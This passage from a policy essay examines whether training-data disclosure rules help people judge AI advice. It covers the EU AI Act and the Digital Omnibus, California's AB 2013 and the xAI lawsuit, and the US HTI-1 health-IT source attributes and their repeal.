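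The loan officer could learn from those instructions how accurate the system is for self-employed applicants, which is what she needs to know. But the developer has some room to leave this out, because it is required only "when appropriate". The instructions also go to the bank, so they help the officer only if the bank passes them on. Applicants get less information than she does. The bank must tell them that a high-risk system helps decide on their loans, but it doesn't have to tell them what data the system was trained on.

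Regulators can get the fullest account of the training data. The technical documentation required by Article 11 includes descriptions, called "datasheets" in the Act's annex, of where the data came from, how the developer selected it and how people labelled it. Article 10 also requires the data itself to meet quality criteria. If regulators enforce this requirement well, users will have fewer flaws to discover.

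Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and remain aware of automation bias. The article therefore covers the problem that Krügel and colleagues studied. But awareness may not help much, since many participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues followed wrong advice despite a warning.

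None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months for listed uses such as lending, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for systems in regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14, but it lets the European Commission limit both for some regulated products where other EU law protects people at least as well.

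### Europe weakens its literacy duty

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act also required companies that develop or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, companies need not guarantee any individual a specific level.

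The European Parliament and Council explain that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened small ones. They still call literacy "crucial" and say it should be a priority whatever the law requires. The Commission must now publish examples of how to comply.

The change matters less for over-reliance than it might seem, because neither version included instructions for companies to check whether employees follow good advice and reject bad advice. A company could probably have complied with either by giving staff a general text about AI, much like the one that did not noticeably reduce over-reliance in Puppart and Aru's experiment.

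Both versions of Article 4 also apply to staff and others who operate AI systems on a company's behalf. They cover a recruiter using her employer's software, but they don't require anyone to train a person who asks a chatbot for moral advice at home. That person is in much the same position as the participants in the 2022 experiments.

### What the public can read

Article 53(1)(d) covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and include those behind chatbots. Developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of each model's training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The duty began in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change it.

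According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the summaries' stated goal is to make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. For example, a novelist may want to know whether a developer copied her books. The summaries were not meant mainly to help people judge a model's advice.

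California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, has a broader audience. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering 12 topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains. The topics include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it and whether it contains personal information. Developers must describe the types of labels, but the law doesn't expressly require them to say who applied them. The law also has no enforcement provision of its own, according to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*.

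Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to overturn the law, and the case depends partly on whether consumers want this information. California's attorney general argues that it will help them choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). xAI has argued that consumers don't care about training data. In March 2026, a district court refused to block the law. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

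The summary could help a consumer choose a model, for example if she wants to avoid companies that train on customers' conversations, but it wouldn't help her decide whether to take the model's advice.

Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defend AB 2013 as the equivalent of an ingredient label. However, a list of datasets rarely shows whether an answer is sound as directly as the word "peanuts" on a label shows someone with a peanut allergy that a food is dangerous for her.

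### Following a user through a summary

Suppose a recruiter asks GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, whether she may give a job to a friend instead of a better-qualified stranger. The model's answer is yes. She looks for the EU summary that OpenAI has published for the model, to find out whether its training gives her any reason to doubt that answer.

Finding a model's summary may take some effort. Developers must publish it wherever they distribute the model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but there is no central register. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries in an exhaustive search that ended in January 2026. The same research group's website, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that apparently lacked one. The researchers call finding the summaries the hardest part of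 their work.

Once she has the document, the recruiter can look for the standard entries. *EU AI Act*, Maynard's dataset compiled from the published summaries, lists a broad size band, a cut-off date and yes-or-no answers about the types of source. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, the template also requires developers to identify the main datasets and summarise the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content. The table shows what these entries could contribute to her decision.

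| Entry | What she could infer about the advice |
|---|---|
| Date when data collection ended | The model may not know about a recent change in employment law |
| Amount of text | Almost nothing, because a huge collection can still be one-sided |
| Main websites scraped | The model may have learned from a careers forum, but she can't tell whether its answer reflects what people wrote there |
| Whether the developer used customers' conversations | Something about privacy, but little about whether the answer is right |
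| Whether the developer used AI-generated data | The model may have absorbed another model's errors, but she can't tell which |

Only the date gives her a clear reason to check anything, and it concerns the law, not the ethics. People's ratings help shape a chatbot's answers, so to assess the ethical advice she would want to know whose ratings were used. The template doesn't require developers to describe the raters' moral views or report how the model performs on dilemmas like hers. She would also need to know what the raters were told to reward, since they may have followed the developer's instructions instead of their own opinions.

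A better summary of the same kind would not solve this. AI Accountability Lab gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, as it does for the usefulness of every summary it has graded from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But the usefulness grade reflects how well people can use a summary to exercise their rights, so even the A+ summaries, all from smaller developers, might not help the recruiter decide about her friend.

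More detailed documents can help users judge an algorithm's advice. Gebru and colleagues completed a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs in which about 78% of the people are men and 84% are white. If software trained on these photographs advised a border guard that a Black woman didn't match her passport, the guard would have some reason to be more cautious about that advice than if the traveler were a white man. But she wouldn't know how cautious to be, because the datasheet doesn't show how often the software is wrong about Black women. A model card with results by group could provide that error rate.

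### The US rule for doctors

The American rule, known as HTI-1, came closest to giving people information about training data when they were making a decision. The US health department's office for health information technology issued it (ONC, 2024), and it applied to certified electronic health records software, which almost all American hospitals use. Developers had to provide 31 "source attributes" describing how they had built, tested and maintained each predictive tool they supplied. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such software.

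The attributes included descriptions of the training data and of uses the tool was unsuitable for. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that developers had to supply them in plain language, either on the screen or through a link. Patients had no equivalent right to see them.

A doctor could do more with this information than the recruiter could with OpenAI's summary. Suppose a tool predicts that an 85-year-old patient can safely go home but, according to its description, was trained only on data from patients under 65. The doctor can compare the description with her patient's age and see that the prediction is less reliable than usual. She also has the medical training to make her own assessment. A patient who read the same description would not be able to do either.

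But she would have to open the description first, and it is unclear how often clinicians did. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people seldom followed links to sources, and a busy doctor may have even less reason to open a description that is identical for every patient. The software could compare each patient with those in the training data and warn her only when the patient differs, but the rule didn't require that.

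ONC proposed scrapping the source attributes in December 2025, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The requirement was then barely a year old, which left little time to demonstrate a benefit. Still, it is reasonable to ask a disclosure rule to show one, because a description costs money and protects nobody directly if doctors don't read it or if reading it doesn't change their decisions.

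The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, kept many other requirements that ONC had proposed cutting, but it removed every source attribute requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), developers may still have obligations under contracts, medical device rules and anti-discrimination law. But they will no longer have a general duty to describe training data to the tool's users.

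### Can experts use disclosure on behalf of users?

Disclosing training data could lead to better advice even for people who never read the disclosure, just as lift inspections protect passengers who never see the reports. A researcher who finds a flaw can publicise it, a regulator can order the developer to fix it and a hospital can refuse to buy the system.

Having a purchasing committee read the description also saves time. If it takes half an hour to read, a committee of five would spend two and a half hours on it in total, while 500 doctors would spend 250. The committee can ask the developer questions and test the tool on the hospital's own records, which an individual doctor can't do between appointments.

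Whitmer and Rashkovich cite the discovery of child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train one of the first popular image generators. The public knows about it only because outside researchers could examine the dataset, which supports openness. But a summary alone would not have revealed the images. It would mainly have helped people identify other models trained on the same dataset.

People who choose models also seem to respond to documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that the cards had a moderate effect on downloads. But this doesn't show that developers chose better models. In the experiment by Correll and colleagues, extra information made people more willing to follow even a discriminatory model, and a well-written card might reassure developers in the same way.

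Outsiders can also put pressure on companies that disclose too little. The AI Accountability Lab publishes its grades and names the models that have no summary, and the news outlet Euractiv has covered its findings. The EU's AI Office is investigating compliance, and developers risk fines. So far, this is mostly evidence that watchdogs can improve disclosures. Showing that the systems then gave better advice would require more evidence.

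Hospitals provide the most relevant evidence, because they choose the systems that advise their staff. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to governing AI in hospitals, lists the source attributes as a required item when a hospital considers a clinical AI tool. It also credits the rule with leading several major academic medical centres to adopt model cards. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals probably expect to use the disclosures, since they would otherwise have little reason to defend paperwork that developers must produce. None of this evidence shows how often a hospital rejected a tool because of its training data.

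The case for expert use therefore counts against the repeal even if doctors rarely opened the descriptions. ONC objected to their clinical utility, but a description that doesn't help a doctor treat patients can still help a hospital decide what to buy. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that commenters on the proposal warned this would leave them to check products themselves and negotiate for features that certification had guaranteed. A large hospital group may be able to insist on a full description of the training data, but a rural clinic has much less bargaining power and probably nobody on staff to read one.
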